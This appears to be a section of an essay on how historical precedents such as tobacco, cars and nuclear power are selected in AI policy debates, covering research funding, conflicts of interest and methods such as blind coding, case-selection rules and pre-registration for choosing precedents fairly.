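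Defenders of such funding reply, largely correctly, that it supports work on questions other people neglect. No company was going to pay for a history of the Baruch Plan, and few history departments would hire someone to write about AI. The sums are also small compared with what industry spends. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that Google spent more on its subsidiary DeepMind in 2021 than the American government spent on all non-military AI.

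Even a small sum can fund much of the research in a neglected field. On Karnofsky's basic terms, a study would cost $3,750 and 40 studies would cost $150,000. That is less than a third of what Philip Morris paid or approved for the work of one historian, David Musto, and it would buy almost as many studies as Hatz found in the whole nuclear literature. If nobody else is paying, the field may adopt one funder's view of which questions matter.

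Coefficient Giving still funds historical research on AI. The AI governance work it may support includes case studies of past efforts to manage dangers, and its *Request for Proposals* set a deadline of January 2026. An applicant could propose a case study of a false alarm, but it would be harder to propose one of a technology that did well because nobody tried to manage it.

### Money from technology companies

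Industry has far more to spend on academic research than any foundation. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021; first circulated in 2020) counted how many of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley had taken money from large technology companies. The data came from the professors' online CVs and websites. Direct funding meant grants or awards, and a broader measure added internships, consulting, other past jobs and company money for graduate study.

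| Professors whose funding was known | Direct funding | Any financial tie |
|---|---|---|
| All computer scientists | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Those working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| Those who had published on the ethics of AI | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

People often repeat the last figure, but it covers 33 people and counts a summer internship the same as a large grant. By this measure Mohamed Abdalla, who co-wrote the paper, has a tie himself, because he once interned at Google, as the paper discloses. The professors who wrote about ethics did not differ from other AI researchers in direct funding, so the companies may have been paying for AI research in general rather than trying to influence ethicists in particular.

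The figures also leave out the 118 professors whose direct funding Abdalla and Abdalla could not establish. The overall share with company grants would be 29 per cent if none of them had such grants and 73 per cent if all of them did. The data stop in April 2020, before the current AI boom.

"The Grey Hoodie Project" did not compare what funded and unfunded professors concluded. The medical reviews of sponsorship did make that kind of comparison, which is why they can measure the bias. The Grey Hoodie figures show that companies had an opportunity to influence the study of AI's effects, but the paper states that it can't prove they intended to.

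A later survey by Aitken and colleagues, including Mohamed Abdalla, examined 100 papers from a leading 2022 conference on language technology. Of these, 44 had at least one author who worked for a company. The survey also found that the works these papers relied on most came from industry more than three times as often as expected. But the expected rate, about 13 per cent in 2022, came from a much broader archive, and the gap would be much smaller if measured against the conference's own 44 per cent. Aitken and colleagues present their findings as evidence of reliance on industry, not as proof that companies have captured the field, and they mention research in which academics with industry money published more and tackled more novel questions.

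*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) discusses a 2024 article in which 17 researchers argued that governments should have strong evidence before they commit to far-reaching rules on AI. The article did not disclose that five of the 17 had ties to companies. These five included Meta's vice president of AI research and founders of several AI start-ups, among them Fei-Fei Li, who later helped to lead California's study. The article was later updated with a note that several authors had other affiliations, but the affiliations were not listed.

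Casper and colleagues are right that readers should have been told about the ties. Calling them "conveniently hidden" goes a little far, since anyone could have looked up who ran AI research at Meta. The omission also doesn't refute the article, and the critics identified no undisclosed ties for 12 of its 17 authors. In their own acknowledgements, the critics thank two of the 17 for helpful discussions.

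Those acknowledgements name no funder. Abdalla and Abdalla recommend that every researcher post complete funding information online. Casper and colleagues, Ord, and Zaidi and Dafoe do not meet that standard, though one sentence from each would have been enough.

Companies also give money to policy institutes. Google has supported both the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which considers much of the New Deal a failure, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, which doubted that AI companies would keep up voluntary disclosure. Groups that share a donor therefore don't necessarily share opinions. But funding may still affect which opinions are represented in Washington, and a company that supports groups on several sides can expect all of them to listen to it.

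### Was tobacco a fair choice?

Both critiques of industry draw on the history of tobacco. In the first, Abdalla and Abdalla say frankly that they wanted a well-documented example and also wanted to use people's "negative gut reaction" to tobacco money. Academics who read early versions had been defensive and had insisted that peer review would catch any bias. Mentioning tobacco made them engage more critically.

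The comparison was openly chosen for its effect. It does show that peer review is not enough to keep a field honest, since medical journals had peer review throughout the tobacco companies' campaign, and one case is enough to establish that. The comparison is much weaker evidence when the paper takes four aims of tobacco funding, such as improving the industry's image and finding sympathetic academics, and looks for examples of each among technology companies. Almost any large donor to universities wants a good reputation and likes to fund people who agree with it, so the same exercise would probably find examples at Coefficient Giving too.

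Casper and colleagues select their precedents differently. Their historical examples are tobacco, climate change, acid rain and the ozone layer, all cases where the warning was sound. They invite readers to guess which of three similar-sounding pleas for more evidence came from a recent debate about AI and which from debates about tobacco and climate change. Someone who asked for better evidence about saccharin in 1977 would have sounded the same, but would have been right.

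Their main proposal doesn't depend on the tobacco story. They distinguish rules about what developers may do with AI from rules about the process they must follow, such as registering large models and reporting accidents. They argue that while poor evidence may be a reason to delay the first kind, it is a reason to adopt the second kind quickly, because those rules produce evidence. They add that lawyers often advise companies not to write dangers down, in case the documents turn up in court. If AI companies follow that advice and no law requires records, future historians may have no equivalent of the tobacco archive.

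The drug industry would have been a closer precedent than tobacco for company money in AI research. Its products are useful as well as dangerous, and outsiders often need a company's cooperation to study them properly. Medicine has usually responded to sponsorship bias by registering trials in advance and publishing who paid for them. Abdalla and Abdalla want a stricter rule that anyone who studies how technology affects society be financially independent. Applied evenly, that rule would also stop historians of AI risk from taking money from people who fear AI, and most of the nuclear studies described here would have needed other funding.

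## Methods that expose and correct a slanted choice

Researchers can show who chose each precedent and for what purpose, and they can use methods that leave less room for choice. This is easier than allowing only financially independent people to study AI, a rule that would be hard to follow in a field with so few funders.

### Counting who cites what

Nobody seems to have counted which precedents different parties use to support which AI policies. The records needed for such a count are public, since US federal agencies post most of the comments they receive on proposed rules, and Congress publishes its hearings.

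The closest attempt is by Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, who counted the sources cited in 2,664 comments on AI. They worked as follows:

1. They searched the official journal of the US government for proposed rules and requests for information about AI. They kept 40 of these proceedings, known as dockets, all of which had led to some government response.
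2. The dockets had drawn 13,698 comments. The researchers dropped 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, mostly from individuals, along with extra attachments and near-identical campaign letters.
3. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model extracted every sentence that carried a footnote, link or reference, together with the source it pointed to.
4. The researchers used simple software rules, Anthropic's Claude models and their own reading to sort the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. They also sorted the commenters into six types, including businesses, universities and civil society groups.
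5. They compared the types with a statistical model that allowed for the length of each comment, the organization that sent it and the docket.

To check the extraction, the researchers marked the citation sentences in 101 comments by hand. About 82 per cent of the sentences Gemini extracted were real citation sentences, and it found about 90 per cent of the ones the researchers had marked. Claude was right about 620 of the 623 sources they checked, but it gave the right industry code to only 84 of the 100 organizations tested.

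Comments from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as business comments of the same length. Trade associations cited about 1.7 times as many as businesses, and only individuals cited fewer than businesses did. Tran and colleagues see this as evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information, at least in public comments.

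The result doesn't show that the other groups used evidence more fairly, because Tran and colleagues did not examine how commenters used their citations. They describe civil society groups as "honest brokers", who widen the range of options, because these groups cite many kinds of source. But a group can cite 40 sources of different kinds that all support the same conclusion. The researchers also found that just 38 organizations made 55 per cent of all citations to a commenter's own work. Thirteen of these organizations were civil society groups and ten were businesses.

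The count can't show which commenters bring up nuclear power or the Red Flag Act. The instructions to Gemini excluded anything mentioned without a footnote, link or reference, which is how people often mention history. A company that warned against "repeating the Red Flag Act" would not have been counted. Dropping short comments also removes one-page letters in which a vivid comparison may be the whole argument.

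To study precedents, researchers would have to find every passage that uses a past technology to support a claim about AI, and record:

- who wrote or said it, and what they stand to gain or lose from the policy under discussion
- the technology, the episode and the year in which the story ends
- the lesson
- the policy, and whether it is stricter or looser than the present rules
- who brought up the precedent

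In hearings, it matters most which precedents a speaker had to choose from. When Altman chose the printing press over the atomic bomb, he was picking between two precedents that Senator Hawley had offered. Leach coded the Senate hearings in passages of one to six lines, about the right length for a precedent. But Leach worked alone, so it is unclear whether a second reader would have sorted the passages the same way.

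Two people should therefore code the same passages without seeing the speaker's name. Researchers usually measure their agreement with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of passages on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80 per cent and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, kappa is 0.6. Tran and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.71 on the location of each citation and a perfect 1.00 on its type. Coders would probably agree less on the lesson of a precedent, because people often leave it unstated.

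An AI model could do much of this reading, but its maker may have an interest in the result. Google, for example, comments on AI rules, and its model extracted the citations. That interest hardly matters for finding footnotes, but it could affect how a model judges whether a story about nuclear power favours strict rules. Researchers should therefore compare the judgements of models from rival companies with each other and with those of human coders.

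The finished count would show whether parties change their precedents when their interests change but the question doesn't. Researchers could also count how many precedents both sides discuss. Tran and colleagues mention an earlier study of the scientific papers cited by congressional committees and think tanks aligned with Democrats or Republicans, in which only 5 per cent of the papers were cited by both sides. If the overlap in precedents is that small, neither side is responding to most of the other's precedents.

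In *Narrative Frames*, Stone (2026) compiled a fixed list of 49 metaphor "frames" by sorting 685 metaphors from an existing database into common themes and comparing the themes with 82 studies of political language. The list has 22 main frames, such as war, journey and machine, and 27 narrower ones, such as race and car. With a fixed list, a coder can record which frames a speaker never uses as well as the ones they do. A similar list of past technologies would show which precedents a speaker leaves out.

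The frames are too broad to identify precedents. "The AI race" would count as a race metaphor whether the speaker meant the space race, which ended with a moon landing, or the nuclear arms race, which led to treaties. OpenAI's remark that developers and users are "behind the wheel" would fit the car frame, but its claim about a British speed limit is not a metaphor. Stone also had to make some debatable choices, such as classing "the path of a boat" as a journey rather than a form of transport, and has not yet tested whether other coders would agree.

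### Disclosing who paid

Nearly every conflict-of-interest policy includes disclosure, according to *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah). In theory, readers who know who paid for a history can allow for any resulting bias. But *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosure can leave people worse off.

In their experiment, 147 students acted as advisers or estimators. The advisers examined six jars of coins closely and suggested what each was worth. The estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and then made their own estimate. They earned more for accuracy. Some advisers also earned more if the estimator's estimate was accurate, while others earned more if it was too high. The researchers told only some of the estimators about this second incentive. The jars were worth $18.16 on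 average. The results below come from Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*.

| What advisers were paid for | Average advice | Average estimate | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 |
| High estimates, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure led advisers to exaggerate more. Estimators discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Their average estimate was almost exactly right, though only because the inflated advice happened to cancel out people's tendency to undervalue the jars. Individual estimates were further off than without disclosure.

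Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons for the exaggeration. Advisers may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, and they may exaggerate to offset how much they expect that person to discount their advice. They returned to both explanations in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Cain also describes a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated house prices or advised on them. Advisers paid for high estimates suggested about $236,000 on average without disclosure and $255,000 with it. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000.

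A warning may also fail because people find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. In another of Cain's studies, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a figure that was 50 per cent too high or too low. Some were told that the figure came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. Their answers still shifted towards the figure, and the warnings made no significant difference. A precedent such as the story of a man walking in front of a car with a red flag may be at least as hard to ignore.

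Later experiments by other researchers found that disclosure can reduce bias when advisers have a reputation to protect, when clients can punish them, or when professional norms require them to put clients first. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) reply that those experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser had lied. Cain was defending his own earlier result, but the reply applies well to selective histories, which need not contain any lies. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran an experiment with coin jars and advisers who had reputations to protect. They agree that mandatory disclosure can make things worse, and suggest that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

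Someone reading a history of the car is better placed than the students, because they have more than ten seconds and can look things up. Disclosure also helps people who were never going to take the author's advice, which is reason enough to require it. The medical reviewers could measure sponsorship bias only because they knew who had paid for each trial.

Readers who know the sponsor still don't know how many cases the author searched, and that number largely determines how much a hand-picked set can prove. A statement such as "We read twelve histories and used these three" would be more useful than a list of donors, and naming the other nine would be even more useful.

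### Listing likenesses and differences

The best-known advice on using precedents comes from Richard Neustadt, a political scientist, and Ernest May, a historian, who taught officials at Harvard a course on the subject. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), they advise anyone facing a decision to first write down what is known, what is unclear and what is only presumed. They also advise listing the similarities and differences between the present case and any proposed precedent before discussing what to do.

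Take the claim that AI needs a single national law because cars did. It is known that American states wrote their own car laws and that the industry grew anyway. It is unclear how much the differences between those laws cost carmakers. The claim depends on the presumption that fifty AI laws would cost developers more. Cars and AI both cross state borders, but a state trooper can stop a car at the roadside, while the computers running an AI model may be a thousand miles away.

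Neustadt and May also recommend a question from the swine flu affair of 1976, one of the few cases that Hansen and Tickner accepted as a false alarm. Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the committee that advised on vaccination, asked what new evidence would persuade his colleagues to stockpile the vaccine instead of giving it to everyone, but the committee did not pursue the question. Someone who cites a precedent for AI could similarly be asked what fact about the past case would make them stop using it.

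The lists take only an hour or so to make. But there is little evidence that they work, because Neustadt and May argued mainly from government decisions whose outcomes they already knew, and nobody seems to have tested the lists in a controlled experiment. The method also starts with a precedent that somebody has already chosen, so a lobbyist can fill in both columns honestly and still leave the audience thinking about cars. Because the lists don't weight their entries, ten trivial likenesses can seem to outweigh one decisive difference.

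### Rules for choosing cases

Political scientists have developed rules for choosing which cases to study. Drawing cases at random guards against cherry-picking, but Seawright and Gerring (2008), in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, warn that it works badly for very small samples. Suppose early regulation harmed four out of eight industries. A random draw of three industries will be all harmed or all unharmed one time in seven, and that sample would be very misleading.

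Seawright and Gerring recommend choosing cases for a stated purpose. They describe seven ways to do it, such as picking a typical case, an extreme one, or one that contradicts the usual theory. Two are especially useful for choosing precedents. A researcher can pick a diverse set, such as some industries with strict early rules, some with mild ones and some with none. A researcher can also pick a pair that is as similar as possible except for the thing under study, such as British and French carmakers in the 1890s.

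These rules require people to give a reason for choosing a case, so readers can check whether the case fits it. An advocate can still make a slanted choice, because they can usually find a reason for the case they wanted. The rules also require some knowledge of all the cases before anyone picks a few. Gisselquist points out in *Paired Comparison and Theory Development* that researchers often lack this knowledge, for instance when they study protests or new political parties. This is a serious problem with new industries too, because a list of industries leaves out those that never got started. In the 1960s, American scientists hoped to use nuclear explosives to dig canals and release natural gas. One obstacle was a 1963 treaty that banned explosions that spread radioactive debris across borders. Few people would think to include nuclear canal-digging in a list of industries that regulation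 stunted.

Someone who studies failures also needs to compare them with cases in which the failure did not happen. There can be far too many of these to be useful, since almost any event in history counts as a case without a nuclear war. In *The Possibility Principle*, Mahoney and Goertz (2004) argue that researchers should include only negative cases in which the outcome was possible. A case qualifies if at least one suspected cause was present and no other condition ruled the outcome out. An industry that flourished under early rules is therefore informative if the rules were strict enough to hurt it, but its success proves very little if they only required a label.

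The same principle would improve arguments about false alarms. To find out how often warnings about new technologies come true, a researcher should count warnings that had some evidence behind them at the time, and leave out fears that contradicted well-established physics.

People have to judge what was possible, and their judgement may depend on the theory under test. A campaigner could dismiss every industry that thrived under strict rules as one that was bound to thrive. Advocates should therefore have to say which cases they rule out as impossible, and why, before anyone looks at the outcomes.

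### Forecasting from analogies

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested a procedure that makes experts consider several precedents. Each expert lists past cases that resemble the present one, rates how similar they are, and matches each one to a possible outcome of the present case. An administrator then works out a forecast from these answers, so the expert can't simply announce a favourite conclusion.

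The researchers tested structured analogies on eight conflicts, asking experts to predict what the parties would decide. Experts who used their own judgement were right 32 per cent of the time, little better than chance. With structured analogies, 46 per cent of forecasts were right. The figure rose to 60 per cent among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Forecasts were no more accurate when experts worked together.

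These are the best figures available for any method of using precedents, but they don't transfer easily to AI. Each conflict had a short list of possible decisions and a correct answer, whereas people still argue about what the Red Flag Act did to British carmakers. The experts with direct experience might also have forecast well without the procedure. Nobody has direct experience of an earlier technology that could do most of what people can.

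A later test, which used only one project, gives the method some support. In *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami asked 55 people who had some expertise but were not specialists to predict whether a European mission to another planet would meet its goals. The mission had already taken place, so the researchers disguised it to stop people from remembering the outcome. A looser version of structured analogies again beat unaided judgement, and this time discussing the analogies in groups improved the forecasts further.

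Litsiou and colleagues also cite an average 40 per cent reduction in error across ten comparisons from three studies. That figure comes from a review by Armstrong and Green, who developed the method and have an interest in its success.

Structured analogies can still be slanted if the experts are biased. Nuclear engineers will think of reactors, and software founders will think of the internet. Experts also know how the famous cases turned out, so they may rate a case as more similar because they like how it ended. A space mission is fairly easy to disguise, but it would be much harder to describe the history of the car without the reader recognizing it.

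Another method starts with a whole class of past cases instead of a few striking ones. To estimate the cost of a new railway, a forecaster looks up how far similar railways went over budget and adds a matching allowance. Since 2004, Britain's transport ministry has told planners to do this. It works reasonably well for railways because there are hundreds of them and people agree on what counts as a railway.

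People disagree about which class of precedents to compare AI with. An advanced AI model is software, a consumer product, a possible aid to weapon makers and perhaps a technology as general as electricity. Governments have treated these classes very differently, and the record of each supports a different policy. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the reference class problem, and it has no general solution. A narrower class contains cases that are more like AI, but fewer of them.

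Reference classes can help assess parts of the argument that AI could cause human extinction. The argument depends partly on steps that have happened before, such as companies hiding test results or governments failing to agree on inspections, and these steps have their own reference classes. Some people who fear extinction object that no class of past technologies can help, because none of those technologies caused it. They are partly right, since no one would be left to record a human extinction.

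Forecasters can't settle the dispute over which reference class is right, but they can keep anyone from using it to slant the result by naming several defensible classes in advance and reporting the answer for each. If all the classes lead to the same conclusion, they don't need to decide which one is right.

### Fixing the pool in advance

In medicine, researchers register a trial before it starts and state which result they will treat as the main one. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large trials that one American agency funded to test treatments for heart disease. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit. After 2000, when registration was required, only two of 25 did. Other changes in medicine may explain part of the fall, but registration is a likely cause because it stopped researchers from searching their results for a favourable one.

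Just as medical researchers can register a trial's methods before it begins, a historian could publish a list of technologies and a rule for judging them before reading the histories. This would prevent them from quietly dropping a case that didn't support their view. It would do less to prevent them from choosing cases they already knew would support it, because historians, unlike medical researchers, often know the outcomes in advance. Everyone who studies nuclear power, for example, has heard of Chernobyl.

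It would be safer to take the list of cases from a source compiled for another purpose, as Allan Mazur did when he used an existing collection of public warnings. For new industries, a researcher could use the product categories in an old industrial census or the chapter headings of a standard history of technology.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed that researchers who disagree should design a study together, which he called adversarial collaboration. In a study of precedents, an AI company and a safety group would agree on the cases before anyone coded them. They should do this by agreeing on a rule for including cases and then accepting every case that meets it. Taking turns to nominate cases would produce a balanced list but no more evidence than a debate between two advocates.

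Such projects don't necessarily bring people's views much closer together. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical spend weeks examining each other's arguments. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent. A dispute about what happened to British carmakers ought to be easier to settle, since the evidence already exists, but people who agree about the history may still disagree about AI.

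### An example: does early safety regulation stunt a new industry?

This question lies behind many of the precedents in the AI debate. To answer it fairly, someone has to decide what belongs in the pool. One possible rule is to include every technology that met three conditions:

- Companies first sold it, or services that used it, after 1800.
- It could kill users or bystanders, or many people feared that it could.
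- At least one rich country regulated its safety within 20 years of the first sales, or already had rules that applied when sales began.

A full pool would be long and include lifts, X-ray machines and many medicines. The eight technologies below are a sample to show how the coding would work. For each one, the coder compares a country that had early rules with a similar country that had weaker rules or none.

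| Technology | Early rule | Comparison | Where fair coders would disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | Britain, 1840 and 1842: inspectors could delay the opening of unsafe lines | United States | Whether to measure track per person, track per square mile or passengers |
| Electric lighting | Britain, 1882: safety powers, and a right for towns to buy out the company after 21 years | United States | Critics blame the buyout clause, which had nothing to do with safety |
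| Cars | Britain, until 1896: a crew of three and walking pace | France | Parliament wrote the rules for steam engines, before the car existed |
| Airlines | Britain, 1919: certificates for aircraft and licences for pilots | United States, with no federal rules until 1926 | British airlines all stopped flying for a time in 1921, but mainly because French rivals had subsidies |
| Nuclear power | United States, 1954: licences for reactors | France | Whether French rules were weaker, or the state simply built the reactors itself |
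| Genetically engineered medicines | United States, 1976: NIH guidelines for laboratories | Hard to find, since most rival countries adopted similar rules | The guidelines bound only laboratories with public money |
| Genetically modified crops | European Union, 1990: approval before release | United States | Whether the rules or unwilling shoppers kept the crops out |
| Commercial drones | United States, until 2016: no flights without special permission | France, which allowed some from 2012 | Whether the industry is making drones, which China dominated, or flying them |

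The coders also need a rule for deciding what counts as stunted. It might read:

1. Measure the industry's output per person in both countries ten years after the first sales, or ten years after the rule took effect if that was later.
2. Code the industry as "stunted" if its output was less than half that of the comparison country, and if records from the time show companies closing, leaving or abandoning plans because of the rule.
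3. Code it as "not stunted" if the gap was smaller than that.
4. Code it as "cannot tell" if there was a large gap but no such records, or if there is no suitable country to compare.

Two people would apply the rule separately and publish both sets of answers. They would probably answer "cannot tell" often. If they did so for three of the eight cases, only five would remain, and that would be worth knowing because many people speak confidently about what history shows.

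Nobody has coded these eight cases, and the result could go either way, but it might depend on a single case. Suppose the coders classified all eight and found four industries stunted and four not. Someone who started out thinking it equally likely that early rules harm 70 per cent of new industries or 30 per cent would still think so. Dropping one stunted industry would lower their confidence in the 70 per cent hypothesis to 30 per cent, while dropping one that was not stunted would raise it to 70 per cent.

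Supporters of either side could have a good reason to leave out a case that also happens to hurt their argument. If electric lighting had been coded as stunted, a supporter of strict rules could fairly object that the harmful clause was not about safety. If engineered medicines had been coded as not stunted, a supporter of light rules could fairly object that the guidelines were not really regulation. Coders should therefore report the result eight more times, leaving out a different technology each time.

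The medicines and the crops also share much of their science, and public fears about one affected the other, so counting them as two independent cases would exaggerate the evidence.

### Who writes the rule, and who pays

The coding rule can also be slanted. Ten years after America's first large nuclear power plant opened in 1957, no country had much nuclear power, but by 1990 France got about three quarters of its electricity from reactors and the United States about a fifth. A critic of licensing would therefore want the longer period. Similarly, the 20-year limit excludes American steamboats, which went into service in 1807 but had no federal safety law until 1838. A 35-year limit would include them.

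Honest people also make different choices. In a project published in 2018, 29 teams of researchers used the same football data to test whether referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not, mostly because they analysed the data in different but reasonable ways. With three time limits, three measures of output, two thresholds and two definitions of a safety rule, there would be 36 ways to code the early-regulation question, and an interested party needs only one that gives the answer it wants. The best protection is to run all 36 and report how many give each answer.

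Even the choice of research question favours one side. Someone who asks whether early regulation stunts industries may learn how much the rules held industries back but not how many deaths they prevented. A safety group would rather ask whether late regulation kills people, and would choose measures that fit that question. Both questions are fair, and researchers could answer them using the same pool of cases and largely the same reading. A legislator needs both answers, because a rule that halves an industry may be justified for asbestos but not for drones.

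The work would not be expensive. At the rate Karnofsky offered for studies of safety standards, it would cost $60,000 to have two coders each spend 50 hours per technology on all eight technologies. Finding someone to pay would be harder, because few people have a reason to. A company with a good story about the Red Flag Act or a campaign group with a good story about tobacco gains nothing by testing it. A government that has already chosen its policy may prefer a report that supports it.

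Opponents could jointly fund the research. Since 1980, the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution from vehicles, has received roughly half its core funding from the American government and half from carmakers. In the 1990s, industry groups disputed two large studies that linked fine particles in the air to early deaths. The institute had independent researchers reanalyse the original data, and in 2000 they largely confirmed the findings, which was probably unwelcome to carmakers. The case shows that funders don't have to control a study's result, though it can't show how often joint funding works.

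An institute like that for AI precedents would need money from both AI companies and safety funders, and it would have to promise to publish whatever it found. Each side would be taking a risk, because AI companies might learn that early rules rarely did much harm, and safety groups might learn that false alarms were common.
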